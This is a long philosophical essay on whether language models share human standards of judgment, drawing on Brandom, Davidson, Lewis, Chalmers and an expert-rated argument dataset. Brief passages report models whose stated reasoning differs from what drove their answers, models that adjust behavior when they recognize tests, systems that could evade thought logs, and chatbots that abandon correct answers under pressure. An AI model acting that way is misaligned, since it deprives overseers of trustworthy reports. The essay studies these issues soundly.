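A developer who trains a model on 10,000 marked essays is in a similar position to the teacher. If the good essays cite sources and all of the sources exist, the marks fit "give credit for a relevant source" and "give credit for anything that looks like a citation" equally well. The two rules лead to different marks once a student invents a source. Developers usually test a model on essays held out of its training, but if those essays come from the same collection, the test is unlikely to show which rule the model learned, just as testing the pupil on other numbers below 1000 would not show how the pupil continues past 1000.

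The model's design and earlier training determine how it will continue. Children's natural reactions play a similar role, but their teacher shares those reactions. There aren't the same grounds for expecting a neural network to continue as people would. Its tendencies aren't arbitrary, because it has learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and current models easily count by twos past 1000. The risk that a model will diverge from people is greater with standards that people apply less uniformly than arithmetic.

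Kripke's point about dispositions is easier to see with a model than with a person. An engineer who has the model's weights could calculate, for any essay, how likely the model is to give each mark. These probabilities would completely describe the model's dispositions, but they wouldn't show which marks were mistakes. To find out, the engineer would have to ask people who mark essays.

### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

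Some philosophers and linguists think that models only match the regularities of human practices. In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguishes norm conformance from norm participation. Conformance is acting in accordance with a norm, while participation includes treating the norm as a reason that people can ask for, offer and dispute. A program that captions photographs conforms to a norm if it produces "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers. A person who says this ought to believe that there is a tiger, and therefore that there is an animal. Somebody can object that tigers have stripes and this animal has spots, or ask who decided that the word should be used that way.

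These disputes are a normal part of using language. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which people tried to clear up a problem of hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Occasionally a dispute reaches a court. In 1893, the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

One might object that the distinction wouldn't matter for a model accurate enough never to need correcting. Schlangen answers that this assumes there is one correct set of norms and that the training data contain it. That seems unlikely for a category like "weed", since gardeners disagree about which plants are weeds.

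Writing about the systems of 2022, Schlangen thought that a system able to explain itself by citing its norms and respond to corrections would be closer to using language meaningfully. Current chatbots do both, at least on the surface. If a user asks why an animal is a tiger, they mention the stripes, and if the user points out that it has spots, they usually correct themselves. It is harder to tell whether such a correction changes what the model is committed to.

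### Brandom's account of asserting

According to the American philosopher Robert Brandom, people who assert something take on a commitment that others may ask them to defend. They are entitled to it if they can give a good enough reason. They may lose that entitlement if the claim turns out to conflict with something else they accept, and they then have to defend the claim or withdraw it. Listeners keep track of each speaker's commitments and entitlements, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping.

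For example, a woman tells her colleagues that a café opens on Mondays, and they arrange to meet there. One of them then finds a "closed Mondays" sign on the door. She can explain that the sign is out of date, or she can take back what she said. If she takes it back, she can't suggest the café for the following Monday as though nothing had happened.

Speakers are also committed to consequences of their claims that they haven't noticed, and these consequences depend on what else is true. In Brandom's example, "it's red" is a reason to think that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't. Knowing what a claim means therefore includes knowing what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out.

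### Claude under challenge

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this account to a short conversation with Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, in November 2025. Muhammad asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, and that AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort". It also listed risks such as dependency and loss of privacy, but concluded that a ban would be disproportionate and recommended regulation, including age limits.

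Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider, using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude replied that these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but didn't fundamentally change its view, because we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely users, those users are choosing less freely, which weakens the argument from free choice. Claude didn't revise that argument or explain why regulation would be enough if companies were deliberately exploiting people.

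In the last prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found AI companions significantly increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this conflicted with its earlier claims and said that a ban would become "more defensible" if companions worked like addictive substances. But it kept using conditional phrases such as "if the data showed", raised complications such as black markets, and never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude could describe what revising its position would involve but didn't clearly retract what it had said.

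The criticism of the second answer seems fair, but the criticism of the third is weaker. Muhammad had made up the studies, so a conditional answer was appropriate, and a careful person who heard about unnamed studies might also say "if that's right". The finding also doesn't strictly contradict the claim about comfort, because alcohol can comfort a lonely person tonight and still leave them worse off in a year. Claude could consistently have kept the claim and only stopped using it as an argument against a ban.

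Muhammad admits that many people would do no better in the same conversation, but thinks the difference is that others can later hold a human speaker to what they said, whereas readers have to supply the continuity between Claude's answers. Muhammad has a point, because a model normally starts a new conversation with no record of the last one unless the product stores it. But this difference would remain even if Claude had withdrawn its claim immediately and plainly, so it doesn't depend on how Claude did in the test.

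### What one conversation can show

A single conversation can show that a model is able to do something. In Muhammad's conversation, Claude recognized that new evidence conflicted with an earlier claim and identified which part of its argument the evidence affected. The conversation can't show how often Claude fails to withdraw a claim, because a model that withdrew cleanly nine times out of ten would still produce a conversation like Muhammad's one time in ten. Jing (2026) points out in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* that sports spectators don't normally credit an athlete with a stable ability after one brilliant move. Nor should they conclude from one poor move that the athlete lacks the ability.

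A better test would repeat the challenges many times on different topics and put the same challenges to people. It would include both sound and unsound challenges, since chatbots sometimes give up a correct answer just because a user objects. A model that withdrew its claim after 90% of sound challenges and 85% of unsound ones would mostly be giving in to pressure. A model that withdrew after 70% of sound challenges and 10% of unsound ones would be much better at responding to reasons, although it would withdraw less often.

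The test should then check whether a withdrawal lasts. If a model has taken back the claim that AI companions benefit lonely people, testers could later ask it whether a health service should offer AI companions to lonely patients. If the model recommends them because of those same benefits, it hasn't revised its position much.

People who take part in a practice also challenge others, and Beran found this missing from several chats with ChatGPT. Beran wanted songs with a quality of "melancholic euphoria". ChatGPT described the quality fluently, but most of its suggestions didn't fit, and the exchanges lacked the productive friction of a conversation between friends. Beran recognizes that this is weak evidence about the model's abilities, because the phrase may not have a definite enough meaning for anybody to get it right. Beran attributes the difference largely to the trust between friends,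 which can keep a conversation going when the meaning is unclear.

### Whether any behavior could settle the matter

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no test of behavior could show that a model takes part in giving and asking for reasons. Fenoglio thinks exchanges between people and language models are asymmetric because only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens, and a model's output counts for something only when people take it up. On this view, taking part requires a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and in which you bear the consequences of losing an entitlement. Making a model more capable would make it more persuasive but would not give it this position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

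This states explicitly what Muhammad's reply about human speakers implied. It is a reasonable account of responsibility, since a university can't excuse an unfair mark by blaming the software. But it seems too strong as a description of who enforces standards, because a model judge that fails a student's essay is enforcing a criterion against a person. Fenoglio could answer that the university gives the mark its force and can overrule it, but then the asymmetry is about who has the final say. A lecturer and a model could give the same marks on the same grounds for years, even though only the lecturer held the kind of position Fenoglio describes.

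### Machines that share a human form of life

Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, argues that machines could share the human form of life completely. He imagines a history in which robots with artificial brains had always lived among humans, eating, sleeping and having children with them, and nobody had noticed the difference for thousands of years. Words like "pain" and "thinking" would have developed to cover both groups. When somebody discovered the difference, neither group would have a good reason to deny that the other had minds. He thinks our own words would cover such robots too, because people developed those words while knowing almost nothing about brains.

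The history of a word may not settle whether it applies to a language model. People talked about gold long before they knew any chemistry, and chemists could still discover that some of the yellow metal people had called gold was something else. Sunday Grève would reply that we couldn't seriously treat a close friend as a mindless automaton just because we found wires in their head.

Even if he is right, his argument doesn't cover chatbots. It requires robots that sweat, sleep and go through puberty, and he accepts that a superhuman robot would probably fail to qualify. He also uses an example from Wittgenstein that counts against reading too much into a chatbot's words. A dog taught to howl when it isn't in pain wouldn't be pretending, because the rest of its life lacks what makes howling a pretense. Similarly, a chatbot's "I was wrong" may not be a withdrawal if nothing afterwards depends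 on it. A view that Beran attributes to the philosopher Gubelmann is more favorable to chatbots. If mastering a language consists in using it, nothing in principle prevents a language model from mastering one, though Gubelmann thought in 2023 that no model had yet done so.

### Shaping what the machine is corrected on

A middle position leaves participation aside and treats alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as a problem about following rules. On this view, people don't automatically apply rules alike either, but common training, social groups and culture keep them close enough to cooperate. An instruction to "leave out the unimportant details" means different things to a doctor and a lawyer, and a longer instruction doesn't solve the problem because they can apply the added words differently too.

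Developers should therefore rely less on lists of exceptions. They can show a model how people carry out the same instruction in many situations, and have people from varied backgrounds tell it whether its attempts are satisfactory. The model should also learn how those backgrounds affect what people expect, because otherwise it may mistake one group's habits for the rule.

This advice is practical and doesn't require deciding whether a model has a form of life. It can't remove the original difficulty, though, because corrections are also examples, and even a million examples would fit many rules. The pupil's mistake might just come at a much higher number. Human teaching has the same limitation, but people go on correcting one another all their lives, while a model usually keeps a correction only for the current conversation unless its developer trains it further.

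### The referee who never plays

If only participants can know a practice's rules, as McDowell suggests, a model that doesn't participate shouldn't be able to judge by them. A soccer referee who has never played shows that a judge doesn't need to do the thing she judges. But she isn't evidence that a judge can manage without any kind of participation, because she trained with other referees, players dispute her decisions, and she knows from ordinary life what being tripped is like.

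At several major tennis tournaments, cameras and software call balls in or out. The system has never played and nobody can hold it to account, but players rely on its calls. This works because a call depends only on where the ball landed, which engineers can specify completely. A soccer referee also has to decide whether a tackle was reckless, which depends partly on what the player could reasonably have seen and controlled at that speed.

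Suppose a model learned to recognize reckless tackles from 50,000 recorded decisions. Suppose also that, on new tackles, it agreed with referees as often as they agreed with one another, and its verdicts depended on the same features of a tackle as theirs. It would then be hard to deny that it applied their criteria reliably to tackles of that sort, whether or not it participated in the practice of refereeing. We would know this only because referees had supplied the decisions we compared it with. Reliable judging therefore seems to require that someone participate in the practice, but the judge doesn't have to be a participant.

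This arrangement works less well when a new kind of tackle divides the referees. Until their association issues guidance, they have to argue about it, and the model has no settled answer to match. The model might still persuade them with a comparison to an older kind of tackle. It would then have contributed a reason to the dispute, which is much of what Schlangen means by participation. Fenoglio, however, would say the comparison counted only because the referees adopted it.

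## Davidson, Chalmers and the interpretation of a model's reasons

Soccer referees who want to know whether a model judges tackles by their criteria have to interpret it. They need to work out what the model treats as true and what it means by words such as "reckless", and they can't settle either question without the other. The American philosopher Donald Davidson studied the hardest form of this problem, where the interpreter has no dictionary and knows nothing about the speaker's beliefs. He concluded that nobody can understand a speaker without agreeing with them about a great deal. Two judges must therefore share many beliefs before either can find fault with the other, but they can still disagree about many reasons.

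### Interpreting a speaker without a dictionary

Davidson called this task radical interpretation. He adapted it from a thought experiment by his mentor, W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains how Davidson's interpreter would proceed. She notes when speakers accept the sentence as true and what they can see at the time. After enough cases, she might conclude:

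Speakers hold "Gavagai!" true if and only if they can see a rabbit.

She treats this as evidence for a second claim:

"Gavagai!" is true if and only if the speaker can see a rabbit.

The first claim is about the speakers, and the second is about what their sentence means. To get from the first to the second, the interpreter has to assume, like Hollis's anthropologist with the brown cow, that people are usually right about what is in front of them. This assumption is part of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent. Assuming consistency helps her find the words for "and" and "not", because she can look for sentences that speakers accept or reject together. She then divides "Gavagai!" into parts, guesses what each part contributes, and tests her guesses on longer sentences.

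An interpreter needs charity because she observes only whether a speaker accepts a sentence, which depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. Many combinations of meaning and belief fit the same observation, just as x + y = 10 has many solutions until someone fixes x or y. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson therefore requires a theory of a speaker's language to interpret the sentences and specify some of the speaker's beliefs at the same time.

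Davidson sometimes described charity as maximizing agreement, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this misleading. If a speaker was facing away when a rabbit ran past, the interpreter shouldn't assume he knows about it. She should attribute to him the beliefs that make the most sense given what she knows of him, and some of these will be false.

### The friend who calls a ketch a yawl

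In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) imagines that you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts with the shorter one behind, but on a yawl the shorter mast stands further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast was and formed a false belief about the boat. Or she may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" differently from you. Davidson thinks the second interpretation is more plausible if her eyesight is good and she had a clear view.

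You could find out more by watching what she says next:

| What your friend sees | If she misjudged the boat | If she uses "yawl" differently |
|---|---|---|
| The same boat close up | "Oh, it's a ketch" | "Yes, a yawl" |
| Clear photographs of ten other ketches | Calls them ketches | Calls them yawls |

However, these tests don't rule out a third possibility. Somebody may have told her years ago that any boat with a shorter mast at the back is a yawl. She would then answer as in the right-hand column, and you could say either that she has a false belief about yawls or that she means something else by the word. If you showed her a sailing dictionary, she might admit that she had been wrong, or she might say that her family has always called such boats yawls. Davidson thought no general principle or evidence could force a choice between a difference in beliefs and a difference in concepts.

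AI systems present the same problem even when they use English words. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. If it labels a dog in the snow "wolf", we could say either that it has mistaken the dog for a wolf or that its "wolf" means snow. Testing it on photographs of empty snowfields would help us decide between the two. Rane and colleagues argue that using the same words as people is not enough to show that an AI system shares their concepts. This also applies to a model judge that praises an essay's "critical analysis".

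### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Some writers have claimed that other peoples, or scientists of earlier periods, had conceptual schemes so different from ours that nobody could translate between them. Davidson noticed that these writers usually explain the foreign scheme in their own language. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, argued that Hopi and English could not be matched, yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

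Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A scheme wholly different from ours would then be a language we could not translate any significant part of. To make sense of this idea, we need a way to recognize something as a language without translating it. Davidson considers two possibilities: a scheme might organize the world or our experience, or it might fit them.

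Davidson thinks organizing makes sense only when there are several things to organize. Someone can organize a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts, but would be baffled if told to leave those alone and organize the closet itself. Similarly, a language that organizes nature has to pick out objects and events. If we can say which ones it picks out, we can translate some of it.

The second suggestion is that a language fits experience when the evidence bears out its sentences. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true. A foreign scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we can't translate. To rule this out, he relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires a statement of this form for every sentence of the language:

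"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence into English. Davidson thinks our understanding of truth, as applied to a language, always depends on translation in this way. If so, we can't make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares one scheme, because if we can't say that schemes differ, we can't say they are the same either.

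### What this means for judges who disagree

Suppose a lecturer thinks a model was wrong to write that a memory study had a control group. This assumes that the model uses "control group" as psychologists do, which is reasonable only if the model gets many related things right, such as that people in a control group don't receive the treatment being tested. If the model also wrote that control groups have roots and need watering, the lecturer would suspect that it meant something else by the phrase, and would no longer think it was wrong about the study.

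The philosopher Ian Hacking illustrates the same point in a 1984 review in The New York Review of Books. You can attribute to somebody the ridiculous belief that eating 600 oranges a day prevents colds only if you assume that they have ordinary beliefs about oranges and colds. So when people assess models or models assess people, an evaluator who can identify a judgment as mistaken already shares a great deal with the person or model that made it.

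Davidson says that meaningful disagreement requires "some foundation" in agreement, but he doesn't say that the foundation has to include the subject in dispute. Mutual understanding therefore doesn't guarantee that two judges share criteria in the area they disagree about. Suppose they agree about 9,900 of 10,000 sentences, and the other 100 are all about what makes an argument good. They agree on enough to understand each other, but they may have no shared standard for arguments.

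Charity may also mislead an interpreter when developers have trained a system to sound right. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true. Training on human ratings makes a model more likely to produce sentences that people approve of, whether or not it holds them true in any useful sense. Suppose raters like the comment "this overlooks other explanations", and a model learns to put it on most essays. Since most essays do overlook some explanation, a charitable lecturer will conclude that the model checks for this. The lecturer would notice the problem only by finding the same comment on essays that discuss other explanations thoroughly.

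Davidson thought that the principle of charity couldn't lead us into massive error, because until we have matched a speaker's sentences with our own there are no mistakes to make. But his claim is about the language as a whole. We could still regularly misinterpret one kind of sentence, possibly including those in which a model gives its reasons.

### Objections to Davidson

Kirk Ludwig questions whether anyone could interpret a speaker from such limited evidence. Davidson's conclusion follows if every speaker can, at least in principle, be interpreted by every other speaker in any environment, which Ludwig notes is a very strong assumption. It is more plausible that every speaker can be interpreted by somebody, perhaps by people who share their surroundings or know a lot about how they learned the language. On that weaker assumption, there might be speakers we could never interpret.

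People can also learn concepts that they can't yet translate. Rane and colleagues describe young children who watch someone pour the same quantity of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and who believe the tall glass contains more. They lack the adult concept of volume, so they have no words for translating an adult's explanation. They acquire the concept by growing up among people who use it, much as MacIntyre thought a person should learn a rival tradition's language. Davidson could reply that the children and adults already agree about glasses and pouring. That seems right, but then his argument allows large differences in concepts as long as there is enough agreement about other things.

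Partial failures of translation such as these are likely to be the most important differences for judging reasons. The Zande word *benge* is another example. "Poison" is a good translation when a bird dies but a poor one when Azande explain why it died. Davidson accepts that such failures occur and says that we can describe them clearly because we can translate most of what surrounds them. But he denies that there is a clear line between differences of concept and differences of opinion.

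Asking which side of the line a case falls on is often useful, even if the line isn't clear. If a model wrongly believes that an essay contains an objection, a lecturer can point to the passage and ask it to look again. If the model counts any sentence beginning with "however" as an objection, correcting it on one essay won't help much with the next, and somebody will have to change how it applies the word "objection".

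Hacking's main objection is that Davidson treats language as too unified. In The New York Review of Books he suggests that people use words in many activities that are only loosely connected. If he is right, two judges' agreement about oranges and tides is weak evidence about how either would mark an essay. Hacking's other work gives examples of people who can read a sentence without knowing how to reason about it. Modern readers of the Renaissance physician Paracelsus may be able to translate his words but not know what would count for or against some of his statements.

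This objection weakens hopes for a shared standard more than it weakens Davidson's argument, which was never meant to guarantee one. It also fits Winch's view that criteria belong to particular practices. Davidson shows that judges who understand each other must agree about many things, but Hacking gives a reason to check separately whether they agree on the criteria of the practice at hand.

### Stated and operative reasons

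A judge's stated reasons are the ones it gives, while its operative reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. Davidson drew a similar distinction for human action in 1963, arguing that a person can have a good reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A lecturer might fail an essay and say that it has no references. This may be true, and a good reason to fail it, but the lecturer may have failed it because the student was rude in class. In that case, he would have passed a polite student's essay with the same fault.

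Language models can also give good reasons that had little to do with their answers, and their written reasoning can omit what influenced those answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) treats written reasoning as only one of four things that overseers can examine, alongside a model's internal activity, its actions and its messages to other AI systems.

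Charity can make this problem worse. An interpreter who tries to make a verdict look reasonable will tend to accept a sensible stated reason, especially one she would have given herself. She can do better by checking other behavior, such as whether the verdict changes when the supposed fault is removed. But she can check only the features she thinks of, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. These limits strengthen the case for looking inside the model as well.

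### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

The American philosopher David Lewis replied to Davidson by giving the interpreter much more information. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, the state of every particle in his body and what would happen to him in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter relies on what a speaker says and does in various surroundings.

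Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones. He wasn't proposing a way of finding out about real people, since nobody could collect all this information. Elliott says in *Radical Misinterpretation* that many objections to Lewis come from misunderstanding how the theory is supposed to work.

Lewis also thought that Davidson relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to start with all of Karl's behavior, attribute beliefs and desires that would give Karl good reasons for it, and only then ask what his words mean. A lecturer who followed this order with a model judge would start with the marks it gives to many essays. She would treat its comments as more behavior to explain, without assuming that they explain the marks.

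His version of charity is also better suited to AI systems. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for Karl's different evidence and training, and to expect him to make the errors we would have made in his position, than to give him our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. An interpreter who applied this advice to a model whose developers rewarded it for pleasing raters would expect some errors in the direction of what raters like. But Lewis assumes that Karl and his interpreters share roughly the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values. This is reasonable to assume about another human, but whether it is true of a model is one of the things people want to find out.

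Lewis later decided that he had focused too much on Karl as an individual. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) describes a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state normally means that a particular number is in memory. If the state no longer plays its usual role in one faulty calculator, Lewis says that the state still means that the number is in memory, because of what it does in calculators of that kind.

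Deciding what kind a language model belongs to is harder. Suppose a developer further trains a general chatbot to mark essays, and an internal state that used to track missing evidence now mostly tracks short paragraphs. If the relevant kind is the original chatbot, the essay-marking model is misjudging the evidence, but if that model is a kind of its own, the state may just represent short paragraphs. Lewis accepted that there may be no single correct interpretation when the relevant kind is unclear.

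### Chalmers's proposal for logging a model's thoughts

Lewis's problem becomes more practical with AI systems, because developers can record almost everything a model computes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, proposes using these computational facts and facts about the model's environment to work out what it believes and wants. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers thinks interpreters need to identify both the proposition and the attitude. For example, a system that represents certain people as being denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

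Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system would list the model's most relevant attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only the judgments active at the time, or the most significant ones.

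An extended version, reason logging, would record operative reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it. If a model judge noticed the missing control group and lowered the mark, the log could show whether it lowered the mark for that reason or for another.

Chalmers widens the idea of an attitude to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, and so beliefs to log. In his wide sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of getting it to 70, although hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. Such attitudes are enough to explain why a model gave a verdict. They wouldn't show that it was committed to its reasons in Brandom's sense, which also depends on what happens when somebody challenges them.

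Chalmers also allows for propositions that our language can't express, for which we might need new notation. Davidson would ask how we knew that the model had such a thought before we could say what it was. Their views may be closer than this suggests, because we could start from what we can translate and extend our own language. Grandmasters have done something similar by learning concepts that researchers extracted from the chess program AlphaZero.

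### Four methods and their limits

To find out what an internal state represents, researchers can look at what normally causes it or at what it causes. They have evidence that a state represents cats if pictures of cats reliably activate it, and further evidence if strengthening the state makes the model start writing about cats. Chalmers uses this distinction to assess four methods that were popular in early 2025, and he thinks none of them yet amounts to thought logging.

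In causal tracing, researchers look for the parts of a model that store a particular fact. They prompt the model with "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it completes the sentence with "Paris". They then scramble its internal activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gives that answer, and restore the original activity piece by piece to see what brings "Paris" back. After researchers altered one of the layers found this way, the model's output placed the tower in Rome and even recommended flying there to see it. But when they began a sentence with "Rome has a tower called", the altered model didn't complete it with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method doesn't reveal a robust belief. The method also handles only one fact at a time, chosen in advance, and doesn't yet extend to goals or probabilities.

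Another method is to train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's internal activity. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to tell which squares had black or white pieces. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so they also changed the internal activity to represent a different board. The network then made moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the information. However, researchers need to know the right answers to train a probe. This is easy in Othello, but for essays they would first need to settle which arguments are good, or at least which faults are present. Standard probes also need separate training for each proposition, and like causal tracing, they don't obviously reveal goals.

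Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one that Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although the interpretations came from Claude itself. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude constantly mentioned the bridge.

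The main limitation for Chalmers is that these units mostly correspond to concepts, and we can't tell what the model thinks from a list of concepts. The concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If the concept of a control group is active while a model marks an essay, we still don't know whether the model thinks the study had one or whether this affected the mark. Some researchers have found ways to detect when a model binds a name to a country, as in "Greg lives in Italy", but only in simple artificial settings.

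The last method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities, so at its best it would serve as a thought log. Chalmers objects mainly that the chain of thought often misdescribes the model's internal process and is likely to omit important parts of it. It also tells us little about systems that reach their answers without written reasoning. Training such a system to report its internal states accurately would require solving the original problem of thought logging.

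Chalmers expects that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade even a good thought log, so a log wouldn't guarantee safety. It would still give overseers evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model's own explanation.

### What makes a model's score mean anything

Interpreters who look inside a model also need to explain why its states are about one thing and not another. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) introduces the problem with a story about Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her the number represents her creditworthiness, and Lucie wants to know what makes it mean that. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but she sees only long lists of numbers, none of which seems to be about credit.

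The bank does better when it describes how the programmers trained SmartCredit. They used millions of old cases in which a human assessor had given someone a credit score, and adjusted the network to bring its outputs closer to the assessors' scores. With different training data, the same program could have ended up predicting people's political affiliations or favorite movies.

Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. They also argue that existing externalist theories rely too much on specifically human features, and that philosophers should adapt these theories before applying them to AI. By contrast, Stalnaker describes Lewis's approach as internalist in *Lewis on Intentionality*. Chalmers thinks interpreters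 can work with either view, by including facts about the environment or by considering only the part of a state's content that depends on the system alone.

Which view we take affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose programmers train a model on lecturers' marks, and it learns to respond only to polished sentences. If its training history makes its scores about the quality of essays, it is wrong whenever it gives a high mark to a polished but empty essay. But if the scores are about whatever the model responds to, they may be accurate measurements of polish. Lucie also asks what in her history led to her score, and neither view by itself answers that. She wonders whether it was her low income, some late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the French film fans she follows on Twitter, and the bank can't tell her.

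## Experts and models rating the same philosophical arguments

Philosophers can't check their conclusions against outcomes, and they have argued about free will and the basis of ethics for centuries without settling either. Some researchers have therefore compared people and models on the narrower task of judging how much an objection weakens a stated position. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), tests fairly directly whether experts and models share a standard, because both rate the same objections on the same scales.

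### Judging an objection when nobody knows the answer

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody has the answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. This definition includes the question of whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but not whether a certain chemical causes cancer.

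Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being. Bob could object that our intuitions about some cases depend on more than consequences, as when we hesitate to kill one person to save five. Or he could object that the theory breaks down in an infinite universe, where adding well-being to an infinite total doesn't make it larger. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the first attacks something more central, and that the second is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the second hardly matters if Alice said she was only talking about finite cases.

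Cooper and colleagues support this idea by pointing to philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments because both sides of a debate accept that many of them are important. This support is weaker than it may seem, because philosophers can agree that an argument deserves a reply without agreeing on how strong it is, and the ratings are mostly about strength.

### Seven ratings for each critique

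Each item in the dataset pairs a position with a critique, a short text that tries to refute it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: how precisely a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort.
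- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue: whether it sticks to one problem.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the proportion by which it should lower the confidence of someone who began by accepting the position. For example, a writer argues that Z follows from either X or Y, that each has an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. If X were false, Z would be only 50% likely, a drop of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6, which matches the drop in Z from 75% to 62.5%.

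To get the overall rating, the rater starts with this product and adjusts it for insight, errors and clarity. A perfect refutation that is confusingly written might get 0.5.

Other rules in the rubric are more particular to one way of doing philosophy. Appeals to authority get no credit, so "most philosophers reject dualism" has a strength of 0 against a defense of dualism. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly use the plausible reading that makes the critique weakest. They also give little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning anyone who held the position would already know it. A lawyer would find the first rule strange, because courts treat the decisions of higher courts as reasons. A person or model that hadn't seen the rubric could therefore disagree with the experts without reasoning badly.

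### How the experts rated and revised

The 2025 version of LMCA contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally). Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951, and five other people rated between 25 and 211 each. Rating a short critique took roughly 5 to 15 minutes. Except for some early ratings, the raters couldn't see where a critique came from, although they could often tell that a model had written it.

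When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the case. An expert who had overlooked something, such as a possible reading of the position, could then add a new rating, and the dataset includes both. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best model judges. This is cross-evaluation on a small scale, since she reconsidered her ratings because they differed from the models'. Some of the ratings used to grade models may therefore have moved toward the models' own.

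*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. These totals imply that more than half of the critiques have no rating from anyone else.

### The argument about Aunt Dahlia

Many philosophers think that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from premises that only describe what is. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample:

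1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique accepts that the conclusion follows but objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the critique: Oesterheld and Cooper each gave it 0.00 overall, and Nguyen gave it 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 overall, with 1.0 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The experts also gave it 1.00 for centrality, so they and the model agreed about what the critique was attacking but disagreed about whether the attack worked.

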